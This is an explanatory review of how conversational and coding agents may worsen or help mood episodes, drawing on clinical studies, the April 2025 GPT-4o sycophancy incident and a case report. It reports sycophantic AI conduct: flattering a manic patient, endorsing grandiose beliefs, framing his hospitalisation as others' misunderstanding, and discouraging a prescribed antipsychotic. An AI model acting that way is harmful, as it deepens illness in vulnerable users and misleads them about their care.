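# How conversational and coding agents should behave with users in mood episodes

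## Mood episodes and the features of AI agents that bear on them

A mood episode is a distinct period of mania, hypomania, depression or a mixture of these, in which a person's mood, energy and behaviour differ from their usual state. Episodes last days, weeks or months, and they often recur. During an episode, people use AI agents much as everyone else does, including chatbots, which answer in text or speech at any hour, and coding agents, which write, run and deploy software over many steps with little supervision. The tone, availability and speed of these agents may help a person who is ill or make the illness worse. The right behaviour probably differs between mood states, since encouragement that suits a depressed person can be wrong for a manic one.

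### The mood states

In mania, mood is abnormally high or irritable, and energy and activity increase. The symptoms must last at least a week and be present most of the day, nearly every day, though any duration counts if the person needs hospital care, according to Lumen Learning's psychology textbook *Depression and Related Disorders*. The person may feel rested after a few hours' sleep, talk fast, jump from one idea to the next and have hugely inflated self-esteem. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Bipolar disorder* (2025) adds reckless behaviour such as overspending, drinking and risky sex. A diagnosis requires at least three such symptoms on top of the change in mood, or four if the mood is only irritable. The episode must also seriously impair the person's life, lead to hospital care or include psychosis.

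Hypomania has the same symptoms as mania in a milder form. *Bipolar Disorder (BD)*, from the US National Institutes of Health, defines it as lasting at least four consecutive days. Other people can see that the person has changed, but there is no psychosis or serious impairment. The boundary with mania therefore depends largely on consequences, and someone in the first days of an episode cannot know whether it will turn out to be hypomania or mania.

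In a depressive episode, a person has low mood or a loss of interest in things for most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks. Sleep, appetite and concentration suffer. Guilt and hopelessness are common, and the person may think about death or suicide.

Manic and depressive symptoms can also occur together, in a mixed state. Until 2013 the American diagnostic manual, the DSM, recognised a mixed state only if a person met the full criteria for mania and depression at the same time. Macellaro, Cafaro and colleagues (2025) explain in *The influence of depressive and manic symptoms on suicidal ideation* that the current edition lets clinicians add "with mixed features" to any episode that has some symptoms of the opposite kind. They analysed 14,213 clinic visits by 903 people with bipolar disorder between 1995 and 2002, using cut-offs on symptom scales instead of formal diagnoses.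 Patients had manic or hypomanic symptoms at 1,025 visits, and at 585 of these they were also at least mildly depressed. The odds of suicidal thoughts at these mixed visits were about 29 times those at visits when the patient was well, compared with 22 times for depression alone. The difference is uncertain, because the researchers could not calculate a margin of error for the larger figure, and when they used raw symptom scores, only the severity of depression predicted suicidal thoughts. But the data clearly show that the two kinds of symptoms overlap, so a user who is full of energy and plans may also be in despair.

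Clinicians diagnose mood disorders by the episodes a person has had. Someone with bipolar I disorder has had at least one manic episode, usually with depressive episodes too, although Bartoli, Cavaleri and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of unipolar mania in bipolar I disorder*, found 26 studies that counted people who had only ever been manic. Someone with bipolar II has had at least one hypomanic and one depressive episode but never a manic one. Someone with unipolar depression, or major depressive disorder, has had only depressive episodes. This last diagnosis can be provisional, because a first hypomanic episode may come years later and because clinicians may not have asked about past highs. When researchers interviewed 368 people at a British talking-therapy service for *Is there a ‘bipolar iceberg’ in UK primary care psychological therapy services?*, about 30% met the criteria for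 bipolar I or II. Other services may differ, but a user who describes only depression may well have had manic or hypomanic episodes too.

### Insight, and why hypomania can feel like health

Insight is a person's awareness that they are ill. Depressed people usually know that something is wrong, even if they blame themselves for it. Mania often removes that awareness, because it alters the judgement a person needs to notice it. They feel confident, their ideas seem obviously right to them, and they see a worried relative as an obstacle. Researchers have to plan for this. In *The Long-term Natural History of the Weekly Symptomatic Status*, a follow-up study of bipolar I, Judd, Akiskal and colleagues (2002) postponed an interview if the patient was severely manic or depressed that day. Their interviewers also graded each patient's account for accuracy, partly by checking for signs of denial.

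Hypomania is harder to recognize. Most people would like to have more energy, think faster, socialize easily and need less sleep, and at this stage these changes have done the person no harm. They may also follow months of depression and so feel like recovery. Many people describe unusual clarity, and some of the work they do in that state is good. The person therefore has little reason to report a symptom. A stranger who sees only cheerful, productive messages is also unlikely to suspect one, whereas family and friends know what the person is usually like.

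### How common the episodes are and how long they take up

WHO estimates that 37 million people, or 0.5% of the world's population, were living with bipolar disorder in 2021. In household surveys of about 61,000 adults across eleven countries, 0.6% had experienced bipolar I at some point in their lives, 0.4% bipolar II, and a further 1.4% milder forms that fell short of either diagnosis. About one in eight adults in the same surveys had experienced a major depressive episode.

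The best evidence on how much time patients spend in each mood state comes from long follow-up studies. Judd and colleagues followed 146 people with bipolar I for an average of 12.8 years, interviewing them every six months at first and then yearly, and rated their symptoms for every week in between. A companion study, *A prospective investigation of the natural history* (2003), did the same for 86 people with bipolar II over 13.4 years. In *Three times more days depressed than manic or hypomanic*, by Kupka, Altshuler and colleagues (2007), 507 outpatients rated their own mood every day for a year, and clinicians adjusted the ratings.

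| Study | Diagnosis | Well | Depressed | Manic or hypomanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judd and colleagues | Bipolar I | 52.7% | 31.9% | 9.3% |
| *A prospective investigation of the natural history* | Bipolar II | 46.1% | 50.3% | 1.3% |
| Kupka and colleagues | Bipolar I | 47.7% | 36.0% | 12.5% |
| Kupka and colleagues | Bipolar II | 50.2% | 37.0% | 10.0% |

Mixed or rapidly changing symptoms make up the rest. In every row, patients spent about three times as long depressed as manic or hypomanic, or more. The review *Bipolar depression* reports similar figures from 15 studies with 3,582 patients, who were ill about 44% of the time and depressed for 72% of that. Full mania is rare even in bipolar I. It took up 2.3% of weeks in Judd and colleagues' study, or about eight days a year, and symptoms milder than a full manic or major depressive episode were far more common than either. People with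 unipolar depression are ill even more of the time. In *A prospective 12-year study of subsyndromal and syndromal depressive symptoms*, 431 patients had symptoms in 59% of weeks.

Judd and colleagues' patients varied widely around these averages. Some had no manic weeks, while one had manic or hypomanic symptoms 82% of the time. Nine in ten had entered the study as inpatients and all were white, so the sample was sicker and less diverse than the population with bipolar disorder.

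The two figures for hypomania in bipolar II are also hard to reconcile, at 1.3% of weeks in one study and about 10% of days in the other. The studies used different samples and thresholds, but memory probably explains part of the gap, since someone who felt well during a hypomania is unlikely to describe it as illness to an interviewer six months later. If so, the lower figure is an undercount. Smaller mood shifts also continue during the "well" periods between major episodes, according to data from the Prechter Longitudinal Study, a newer American cohort described in the Brain and Behavior Research Foundation's *New Research Underlines the Importance of Recognizing Mood Instability*.

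If 0.5% of users have bipolar disorder and spend a tenth of their time manic or hypomanic, a developer can expect roughly one user in two thousand to be in that state on a given day. Many times more users are depressed. The estimate assumes that people use agents equally in every state, which may well be false, because manic people are awake longer and have more to say.

### Standard care

Treatment of bipolar disorder usually combines medicines with psychological and social support. WHO lists mood stabilisers, such as lithium, and antipsychotics as the proven medicines for acute mania, and warns against taking antidepressants during a manic episode. Patients usually stay on medication for at least six months after their symptoms have gone, and for longer if they have had several episodes. Regular sleep is important, and so is monitoring mood, because patients can learn their own early warning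 signs. *Changes in sleep can signal hypomanic episodes days before they begin* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which researchers used wearable devices for a year and found shifts in sleep and activity up to three days before a hypomanic episode. Clinicians also teach families about the illness. A WHO leaflet (2019) advises patients to find at least one trusted person who can warn them when they seem unwell. Some patients also write a plan, while well, for what others should do if an episode starts.

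### Engagement, validation and friction

Three features of AI agents bear on this illness in particular. The first is engagement, which means how long, how often and how intensely a person uses an agent, along with the design features that increase this. Unlike a friend, a chatbot is available all night and replies within seconds, and if it stores memories of earlier conversations, the user can pick up where they left off. In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous says that conversations can go on for days or weeks, and lists exchanges of thousands of messages among the risk factors for harm. Companies also have commercial reasons to want people to come back. Heavy use alone isn't a sign of illness, since many healthy people spend ten hours a day with a coding agent for work.

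Validation means telling a user that their feelings, beliefs or plans are justified, and the difference between the three matters. An agent validates a feeling when it tells a user that it must hurt to have a family who doubt them, a belief when it agrees that the family is jealous of the user's genius, and a plan when it helps the user resign because of that belief. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this is inaccurate or against the user's interests.

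Much of that tendency comes from training. Developers have a model write answers to many prompts, score the answers with reward signals, and adjust the model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. Some of these signals reflect what users like, and users often like agreement, so the model learns to agree. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) calls sycophancy a recognised consequence of optimising for user satisfaction, and counts personalisation and memory among the features that serve this aim.

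The best-documented example is an update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, that OpenAI released to all users on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Besides flattering users, the updated model was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

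The usual tests missed the failure because they measured approval too. The small share of users who tried the new model before release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before release looked specifically for sycophancy, and the company relied on the favourable numbers. In its first statement, quoted in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the failure on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. Relying on such feedback is a serious weakness with users in mood episodes, because a hypomanic user can rate a reply within seconds, while the consequences of the plan it endorsed appear weeks later. OpenAI did not report how these users fared during those few days, so the incident is evidence of where sycophancy comes from but little evidence of how much it harms them.

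Friction is the effort, delay or expense involved in acting on an impulse. Shops close at night, a website takes weeks to build, and a business partner needs persuading. These obstacles give a mood time to pass, although most of them were not designed to protect people in mania. Product designers generally try to remove friction because it annoys customers, and for most users on most days this is a clear improvement.

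A chatbot on its own only produces words. It can draft a resignation letter or praise an investment at midnight, but the user still has to send the letter or move the money. A coding agent acts on files, servers and accounts. With the right permissions, it can build and publish a website overnight, delete the old one and run up computing charges while the user may be asleep or busy with another project. Developers can make the agent stop for approval before such steps, but users can often turn this off. A coding agent can also help a depressed person by doing work they cannot face. Users reveal feelings and beliefs to chatbots that they mostly do not reveal when fixing a software bug, so a developer of coding agents may have less evidence for judging a user's state.

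### Mania, psychosis and "AI psychosis"

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, chiefly in the form of delusions (fixed false beliefs) and hallucinations. Mania is a disturbance of mood and energy. A person can have either without the other, and schizophrenia and severe depression can both bring psychosis without mania. Still, psychosis and mania often overlap. *Comorbid Schizophrenia and Psychotic Symptoms in Patients With Bipolar Disorder* (Shao, Shao and Bentall, 2026) pooled 285 studies and found that 63% of people with bipolar I and 17% of those with bipolar II had been psychotic at some time. Delusions were more common than hallucinations. These lifetime rates are approximate because results varied widely between studies. Judd and colleagues' patients had prominent psychotic symptoms in only 2.3% of weeks, and just over half of the patients never had them.

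Since 2025 the press has used "AI psychosis" for a wide range of crises that involve chatbots. The term is not in any diagnostic manual. Torous complains in the Harvard Gazette that people now apply it to any case in which AI plays a part, and says that the wave of patients he expected in his clinic never came. He and his co-authors would rather ask whether the chatbot in each case set off a first illness, amplified an existing one, helped develop a delusion, or was only the subject of the delusion. James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at King's College London, told *Wired* that "psychosis" is "a misnomer" because the reported cases consist mainly of delusions (quoted in O'Toole, 2025, *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*, a post to a linguists' mailing list).

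The label "AI-associated psychosis" names the delusion and leaves out the mood, a problem for mania that neither objection quite addresses. The delusions in these stories are often grandiose or messianic, as is typical of mania, and the people have often stopped sleeping. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot. Her clinicians called this AI-associated psychosis, but she had also gone 36 hours without sleep while taking a prescribed stimulant, and she arrived agitated, with rapid speech and racing ideas, which are classic manic signs. The label also misses people who were manic or hypomanic without any delusion, and who may have spent their savings or quit a job with an agent's help. A case report under this label is evidence about mania only if it records the person's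 sleep, speech and energy as well as their beliefs.

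## How validation, long engagement and low friction could affect mood

Most explanations of how chatbots might harm people with mental illness concern delusions. A user states an unusual belief, the chatbot agrees, and the belief hardens over many exchanges. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned of this in 2023. In 2025 he argued that mania needs a separate explanation, in which confirming false beliefs is probably not the main mechanism. He proposed that chatbots could raise mood and energy in four ways: reinforcing elated mood and self-esteem, keeping pace with racing thoughts and talkativeness, fuelling hypersexuality (a sudden, uninhibited increase in sexual drive), and reducing the user's sleep.

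Østergaard offered this as a hypothesis. Older research on bipolar disorder supports the ideas about sleep and reward fairly well, but gives very little support to the other two. None of that research involved chatbots.

### Østergaard's conversation with ChatGPT

Østergaard tried the idea out by opening a new account on the free version of ChatGPT and writing as if he were at least hypomanic. By its third reply, ChatGPT was telling him that he had earned his high spirits and asking how he would celebrate. It followed him when he jumped between subjects, answered at once and often ended with a question that invited more. He pretended to be flirting with a waitress during a family dinner, and ChatGPT drafted a text message for him to send her. It also helped him plan an "astro-crypto" company whose currency would respond to the positions of the planets, suggesting the name AETHERIUM and writing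 a pitch that promised "fate, frequency, and flow". He did not test the effect on sleep, and remarked only that the exchange could have gone on all night.

Østergaard then dropped the pretence and told ChatGPT that the whole conversation was meant to prove that chatbots can be risky for people prone to mental disorder. He asked if it could see the problem. ChatGPT accurately replied that it mirrors a user's tone and supports their goals, so it might reinforce grandiose thinking, and that even slight encouragement in a high-energy conversation could lead someone to do things they later regret. Østergaard wondered whether a chatbot could do this analysis unprompted and adjust its tone accordingly.

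That last exchange is weaker evidence than it looks that the model can detect mania, because Østergaard's question already contained the diagnosis. A sycophantic model would agree with the diagnosis even if it could not have reached it alone. Østergaard noticed some flattery in the reply.

Østergaard also acknowledged that this was a single conversation, that he had set out to prove a point, and that he may have led the chatbot on, though he still thought it more likely than not that the tone was typical. He didn't compare the replies with those given to a user who was merely cheerful, for whom most of them would have been harmless. Because he was only acting, the conversation shows what replies a manic user of that model might have received in 2025, but not whether such replies make anyone more manic.

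### Praise, progress and reward

The best-developed psychological theory of mania, the reward hypersensitivity model, holds that people prone to bipolar disorder react unusually strongly to signs that they may gain or lose something they want. Striving and success make them more energetic and confident, which leads to more striving and, at the extreme, to hypomania or mania. Failure and loss lead to depression. *Risk for bipolar spectrum disorders associated with positive urgency* lists longitudinal findings supporting the model, including work by the psychologist Lauren Alloy. People with high reward sensitivity were more likely to develop a bipolar disorder, developed it sooner, and more often progressed from a milder form to a more severe one.

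Studies of life events test this more directly. *Social and environmental variables as predictors of mania* (Johnson and Weinberg, 2022) reviewed 30 studies that followed people over time. Manic symptoms increased after people attained a goal, such as marrying, having a child or finishing a degree. The first study to find this had 43 participants with bipolar I, and the result held when the researchers removed events that the illness might have caused. Two further studies, with 125 and 68 participants, replicated it. Depressive symptoms did not change after such events, and goal attainment seemed to matter more than pleasant events in general. In a separate daily monitoring study, people with bipolar disorder became more active than controls after some initial progress towards a goal.

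If these findings carry over to AI agents, a chatbot's compliments may affect mood less than real progress does. A coding agent that delivers a working prototype at 2 a.m. helps its user reach a goal and gives them several new ones to pursue. But nobody has tested whether finishing a prototype has an effect similar to getting married or earning a degree. Most of the studies were also large enough to detect changes in symptoms but not new episodes.

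The effect probably also depends on the user's mood at the time. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Temporal Dynamics of Reward Dysfunction in Psychiatric Disorders* that reward hypersensitivity in bipolar disorder comes and goes with mood. In mania or hypomania, people may be drawn too strongly to signs of reward and may keep pursuing a goal despite bad results. Between episodes and in depression, the same people may have a normal or blunted response to reward. Praise that is harmless to a user between episodes could therefore harm that user during mania or hypomania.

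Some users will welcome the praise because they value the state they are in. *Positive beliefs about mania held by individuals with bipolar disorder* (Luksaite, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 studies, mostly interviews, in which people described enjoyment, vitality, achievement and creativity. The paper explains the danger with a model of "ascent behaviours", in which a person notices their mood rising, takes this as proof they can achieve anything, and works without rest, which raises their mood further. A chatbot that congratulates the user on their energy endorses the belief that keeps this cycle going. Positive beliefs about mania are far from universal, however. Of 103 people with bipolar disorder in one survey, 75 said they would get rid of the condition permanently if they could.

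An agent can avoid flattering a manic user without arguing or criticizing, which could be activating too. Johnson and Weinberg found that family conflict and parental criticism predicted worse or longer-lasting manic symptoms in several studies of young people, perhaps because conflict is agitating. Other studies found no such link, and findings about parents may not apply to chatbots.

### Racing thoughts and sexual behaviour

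Human listeners slow a manic conversation down because they lose track, interrupt, get tired and go home. A chatbot follows every change of subject in seconds. This could plausibly keep racing thoughts going, but the clinical literature on triggers of mania barely covers the speed of a conversation partner. Writing an idea down might also have the opposite effect, by letting the person put it aside. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, speculate that disorganised language of the kind people produce in psychosis and mania might provoke unusual and undesirable replies from a model because it differs so much from the model's training text.

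A chatbot could affect hypersexuality in two ways. Sexual conversation with it might strengthen the drive and so worsen the mania, though there is no good evidence either way. It could also make it easier to act on a drive that mania has already strengthened, as with the text message to the waitress in Østergaard's example. That harm would be real even if his character became no more manic. The review by Luksaite and colleagues describes consequences of hypersexuality ranging from regretted flirting to infidelity, unwanted pregnancy and the end of relationships. Researchers have rarely asked patients about this directly, and the only study of sexuality in that review was based on interviews with five people.

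### Sleep loss

The idea that lost sleep can bring on mania is much older. In *Sleep reduction as a final common pathway in the genesis of mania* (1987), Thomas Wehr and colleagues argued that different triggers, such as a bereavement, a long flight or a drug, might all work by depriving a person of sleep. Because mania also causes insomnia, the process could sustain itself after the trigger had gone. According to *Is SARS-CoV-2 a Risk Factor of Bipolar Disorder?*, Wehr's group also described four patients that year, not all previously diagnosed with bipolar disorder, who became manic or hypomanic after one or more nights without sleep.

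Psychiatrists have used sleep deprivation to treat depression, so there is experimental evidence too. *From Pharmacological Trigger to Manic State* (Park, 2026) reviews it. In one experiment, researchers kept nine depressed patients with rapidly alternating episodes awake for 40 hours, and rated seven of them as manic or hypomanic afterwards. The group was tiny and chosen for its instability, and the raters knew who had been kept awake. In a larger series, 206 patients with bipolar depression went through three cycles of total sleep deprivation. Ten became manic and twelve hypomanic, or about one in nine. Some of them might have become manic or hypomanic anyway, since similar proportions do so on antidepressants, and none of those drugs has a significantly higher switch rate than placebo.

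Sleep deprivation also briefly relieves depression. Over half of depressed patients improve after one night without sleep, although 83% of those who improve and are unmedicated relapse after the next night's sleep. So if a depressed user with bipolar disorder works through the night with an agent and feels wonderful in the morning, this may be a temporary improvement or the start of a manic episode, and neither the user nor the agent can tell which.

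Evidence from everyday life is less consistent. Across 17 studies of early symptoms, disturbed sleep was the most common precursor of mania, reported by a median of 77% of patients. But patients' recall may be shaped by what they expect to remember, and a short night may be the first sign of an episode that has already begun. Prospective studies avoid the recall problem. In *The dynamic interplay between sleep and mood* (Lewis, Tilling and colleagues, 2023), 649 people with bipolar disorder reported their symptoms every week for 21 months. Insomnia and depression each predicted the other, but the links between insomnia and manic symptoms were weak in both directions. A smaller study in Johnson and Weinberg's review did find that events that disrupted sleep predicted hypomanic symptoms, while other schedule disruptions did not.

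Lewis and colleagues' result seriously challenges a simple version of the theory, but is less of a problem when applied to a user at a keyboard. Their questionnaire measured trouble falling asleep, trouble staying asleep and waking too early. Someone who stays up because a project is going well has none of these problems. Weekly reports would also obscure the effect of one very short night, and the links varied a great deal between participants. Irregular sleep may also matter more than short sleep. The review *Sleep and psychiatric disorders* concludes that night-to-night variation predicts relapse better than the average amount of sleep.

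Treatment studies support the same conclusion as the experiments. *Vulnerability to bipolar disorder is linked to sleep and sleepiness* reports that psychological therapy for insomnia between episodes lowered the rate of manic and hypomanic relapse. In *Treatment of a rapidly cycling bipolar patient by using extended bed rest*, Wehr, Turner and colleagues reasoned that artificial light might provoke bipolar illness by letting people stay active at night, and they treated a patient with long hours of rest in darkness. Chatbots may make it even easier to stay active at night, because people can talk and work with them at three in the morning, when there is usually nobody else to talk to or work with.

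Most people who lose sleep never become manic, so sleep loss is at most a trigger in people who are already vulnerable.

### The feedback loop

Østergaard's routes describe how a chatbot might affect a user. Dohnány and colleagues, including senior author Matthew Nour, an Oxford psychiatrist, add the user's influence on the chatbot. They call the process bidirectional belief amplification.

1. The user expresses a belief, such as a suspicion that colleagues are excluding them.
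2. The model adapts. It generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, along with any stored memories and custom instructions, so the suspicion becomes part of the material it works from. Training on human ratings has also made it inclined to agree.
3. The user reads a fluent, confident reply that seems to come from an impartial source, and becomes surer of the belief. They may also grow more attached to the chatbot.
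4. The user's next message expresses the belief more strongly, and the model adapts to that. Meanwhile the user may be seeing less of the people who would have disagreed.

To test the idea, the researchers had one copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play a user with some degree of paranoia, and another copy play the chatbot. Each ten-turn conversation began with the user wondering whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of a lunch. The chatbot had one of six personalities, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. A third copy of the model rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. Over 300 conversations, the paranoia rating of a chatbot message predicted that of the user's next message (coefficient 0.37), and the user's ratings likewise predicted the chatbot's (0.45), after controlling for each side's own earlier ratings.

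The model did adapt to a paranoid user, but the simulation is weaker evidence of how a person would be affected, because the "user" was the same language model under different instructions, and it too tends to go along with whatever it reads. The simulation also didn't test mania, although two of the authors report similar dynamics in their own patients with emerging psychosis and mania. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

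The same steps are plausible for mood. A hypomanic user writes fast, with exclamation marks and big plans. The model matches the style and treats the plans as the task, so the user feels understood and more excited, and writes an even more excited message. This loop need not keep escalating. If each side passes on only part of a change, the excitement fades over a few turns or a few days. In Lewis and colleagues' data, about 40% of an unusual rise in manic symptoms remained a week later, on average, which gives a rough idea of how strongly moods return to normal by themselves. A chatbot would have to add a good deal to overcome that, at least in people like their participants, whose average age was 52. Lost sleep is the most obvious thing that could keep the mood rising, because its effects continue after the user closes the chat.

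A person who is already becoming ill may also use a chatbot heavily because of the illness, and this use may then make the illness worse, as Olisaeloka and colleagues point out in their account of AI psychosis.

### Rumination, reassurance and withdrawal in depression

Psychologists have identified several habits that prolong low mood in depression, and a sympathetic chatbot that is always available could encourage each of them.

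Rumination is repetitive, passive thinking about one's bad feelings and their causes and consequences. *Transdiagnostic factors in symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress* distinguishes brooding, which leads to no action, from reflection, which aims at a solution. People who ruminate are more likely to become and stay depressed, and experiments indicate that rumination itself worsens mood, according to *A parallel-group randomized controlled trial of a culturally adapted, rumination-focused cognitive-behavioral therapy*. A user can go over the same failure with a chatbot for hours, and each kind reply that asks how it felt invites them to go over it again. But a chatbot could also turn brooding into reflection by asking what the user might do next. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, survey respondents described both venting and deeper reflection,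 but it is hard to tell from such answers which they were doing. A chatbot that copies ordinary therapy may not be enough to break the habit. Li and Tang (2024), in *A systematic review of the effects of rumination-focused cognitive behavioral therapy*, note that standard cognitive behavioural therapy seems less effective against rumination, which is why clinicians developed a version that targets it.

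Reassurance seeking follows a similar pattern. In James Coyne's interpersonal theory, which *Hello Darkness, My Old Friend* summarises, a depressed person asks those close to them for comfort, doubts that the comfort is sincere, and asks again until the others become irritated and pull away. *A theoretical review of interpersonal emotion regulation in eating disorders* explains that reassurance briefly reduces anxiety, and that this relief makes people more likely to ask again.

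A chatbot never becomes irritated, so the user avoids the rejection that causes much of the harm in Coyne's theory. But the user can also keep seeking reassurance long after another person would have lost patience. Their doubt about the reassurance may also get worse, because a user who knows that the chatbot is kind to everyone has good reason to discount what it tells them. Direct evidence is scarce. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* found that chatbot dependence was associated with anxiety, and it suggests that instant answers may encourage reassurance seeking. But the study surveyed students only once, so the association may exist because anxious students turned to chatbots more.

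The remaining concern is withdrawal from other people. *Interpersonal stress generation among young adolescents* reviews earlier research in which withdrawal and reassurance seeking each predicted more bad experiences with peers and fewer good ones. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that socially anxious people may come to prefer a chatbot because it cannot reject them and has no needs of its own. That preference would be harmful in depression. In the studies that Johnson and Weinberg reviewed, poor social support predicted worsening depression in people with bipolar disorder, although it did not predict mania. A chatbot might do some good by helping a user write to a friend, but it might do harm if it takes the friend's place.

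### Behavioural activation

Behavioural activation, an established treatment for depression, is a short, structured therapy in which the patient plans activities that bring pleasure or a sense of mastery, cuts down on those that maintain the depression, and solves the practical problems that get in the way. The activities can be very small, such as a walk around the block. Zou and colleagues describe a cycle that this treatment might interrupt. Depressed people have trouble recalling specific good experiences, so they expect little from new ones. Effort seems not to be worth it, so they attempt less and have fewer good experiences that could change their expectations.

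Avoidance may be the crucial part. *Early reduction in aversive Pavlovian bias as a mediator of anhedonia improvement* describes patients who completed computer tasks while receiving behavioural activation in the English health service. The therapy reduced their loss of pleasure early on, and a change in their automatic responses to possible unpleasant outcomes statistically accounted for all of this improvement.

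Behavioural activation does not always need an expert to deliver it. *Effectiveness of lay workers delivering behavioural activation for people with depression* pooled six randomised trials and found a small benefit of 0.28 standard deviations, though results varied between trials and the risk of bias was high. Versions delivered over the internet have shown moderate effects, according to *Evaluating the necessity of booster sessions in relapse prevention for depression*, but few researchers followed patients for long. These results make it reasonable to hope that an AI agent could help too, but they do not show that one does.

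Low friction is useful in depression because starting tasks is hard. A chatbot can reduce "sort out my finances" to opening one envelope. A coding agent can set up a neglected project and leave its owner with a ten-minute task. But if the agent finishes the whole project, it removes a burden without giving the user an experience of mastery, which is part of what the therapy tries to provide. An agent can also make avoidance easier, for example by writing a polite excuse for missing a dinner.

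### Why one fixed style cannot suit both

Suppose two people each ask a coding agent to build a website for their new business and publish it tonight. One has been depressed for months and has put the job off every day. The other has slept three hours a night this week and has already told his employer that he is leaving. Quick, cheerful, competent help may be the best thing that has happened to the first person in weeks. The same help could harm the second, because the time it once took to build a website was perhaps his best protection.

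An agent that removes obstacles will lead users to do more in both depression and mania, which helps if they were doing too little and hurts if they were already doing too much. People in depression expect too little reward and feel the effort too keenly, so they never start many worthwhile things. Mania makes the reward look certain and the effort trivial, so people depend on outside obstacles for the restraint that judgement normally provides.

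Neither a cautious style nor an encouraging one suits all users. Depressed users far outnumber manic ones, so an agent that slowed everyone down would mostly hinder people who already find it hard to act. Encouraging everyone would spur on manic users, who already act too readily.

Even if an agent knew the user's mood, it would also need to consider how much harm an act could do and whether the person could undo it. Low friction is dangerous in depression if the act is a resignation letter or a suicide attempt. In a mixed state, a person can have the despair of depression and the energy to act on it. *Circadian, Reward, and Emotion Systems in Teens prospective longitudinal study* suggests that some mixed states may be rapid swings between despair and high energy within a day, so an agent's judgement of a user's mood could be out of date by the evening. If the findings on goal attainment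 are right, a depressed person with bipolar disorder might also do better with small, limited activities than with an exciting new venture.

### What would count against each mechanism

A correlation between heavy use and mania would not settle whether any of these proposals is right, since mania itself makes people talk more, sleep less and start projects. Stronger evidence would come from following the same people over time to see which change comes first, or from randomly varying how an agent behaves. The routes also overlap. A long, exciting conversation at night involves praise, speed and lost sleep together, so a study that changed only one of them could rule that one out but leave the others untested. Each of the following results would count against one of the proposals.

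| Proposed mechanism | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Praise and goal progress raise manic symptoms | In people prone to mania, energy and symptoms rise no more after praise or a finished project than after neutral replies or an ordinary day |
| Fast replies sustain racing thoughts | Slower, shorter replies make no difference to how fast users write or how often they change the subject |
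| Sexual conversation worsens mania | Sexual drive rises before such conversations begin and does not rise further after them |
| Night-time use brings on mania through sleep loss | Late sessions start only after sleep has already shortened, or long daytime sessions are followed by just as much mania |
| User and model amplify each other's mood | Models do not follow the user's tone, or randomly changing a model's tone leaves the user's mood the same |
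| Chatbots feed rumination and reassurance seeking | Users who return to the same worry ask about it less over time, and their mood improves |
| Chatbots encourage withdrawal | Depressed users see friends and family as much as similar people who do not use chatbots |
| Low friction assists behavioural activation | Depressed users who get help with first steps do no more than before, or do more without feeling better |
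| Low friction helps in depression and harms in mania | Delays before risky acts prevent no harm in mania, or easier first steps help manic users as much as depressed ones |

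## What psychiatric services have recorded

Psychiatrists have published a few accounts of people who talked to chatbots while manic. These are better evidence than Østergaard's conversation, in which he pretended to be manic, because the patients were really ill and their doctors could sometimes read what the chatbot had written. Hospitals have also searched their records for mentions of chatbots, and some former patients have sued OpenAI.

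### A manic episode after heavy drug use

The most detailed account, from London, is *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026). It describes a man in his 30s who came to an emergency department with his partner and a friend after about a week of strange behaviour. The behaviour had started after a recreational event at which he took about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, a liquid preparation of psilocybin, a gram of ketamine, two lines of cocaine and four beers. He had then slept about five hours in total over six nights. He was euphoric and irritable, talked fast, jumped between ideas and was overfamiliar with strangers. He believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and that someone should study its link with AI. He had no psychiatric history, knew of no mental illness in his family, and had normal blood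 tests. The doctors did not scan his brain, because the drugs were an obvious explanation and he had no neurological signs.

During that week he had long, emotional conversations with ChatGPT (GPT-4o). He called this "post-psychedelic integration", meaning an attempt to make sense of the drug experience. He gave Shah and Morrin a transcript that begins after the drug-taking and ends with him in the emergency department, waiting for doctors to detain him. ChatGPT praised his insights throughout. It told him he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness", and when he asked whether his ideas could make him a billionaire, it said he had "a billion-pound brain". It suggested ways to brand and promote his revelations. When he mentioned his insomnia, it told him he was "glowing from the inside out".

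Its answers to medical questions were more dangerous. He asked what mania was, and ChatGPT replied that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was checking in and wanting care. The claim about insight is correct, but the reassurance does not follow, because a person can ask about mania and still be sure that they do not have it. ChatGPT also told him that he was in hospital because other people could not see his inner awakening and mistook it for illness. It recommended supplements and discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic prescribed by the emergency doctors. He refused the drug and told them that the chatbot's advice had influenced him.

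The same conversation contained some good advice. ChatGPT told him to get enough sleep, not to leave his job without a plan when he wanted to become a musician, and not to publish an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. When he asked if he had created a parallel universe, it agreed only in the sense that his perception had changed. Its replies therefore discouraged several of his plans while validating the beliefs behind them. ChatGPT would have scored well on a safety test that checked only its advice on jobs and sleep. Shah and Morrin found no request for flattery in the transcript, though he could have made one in a chat they did not see.

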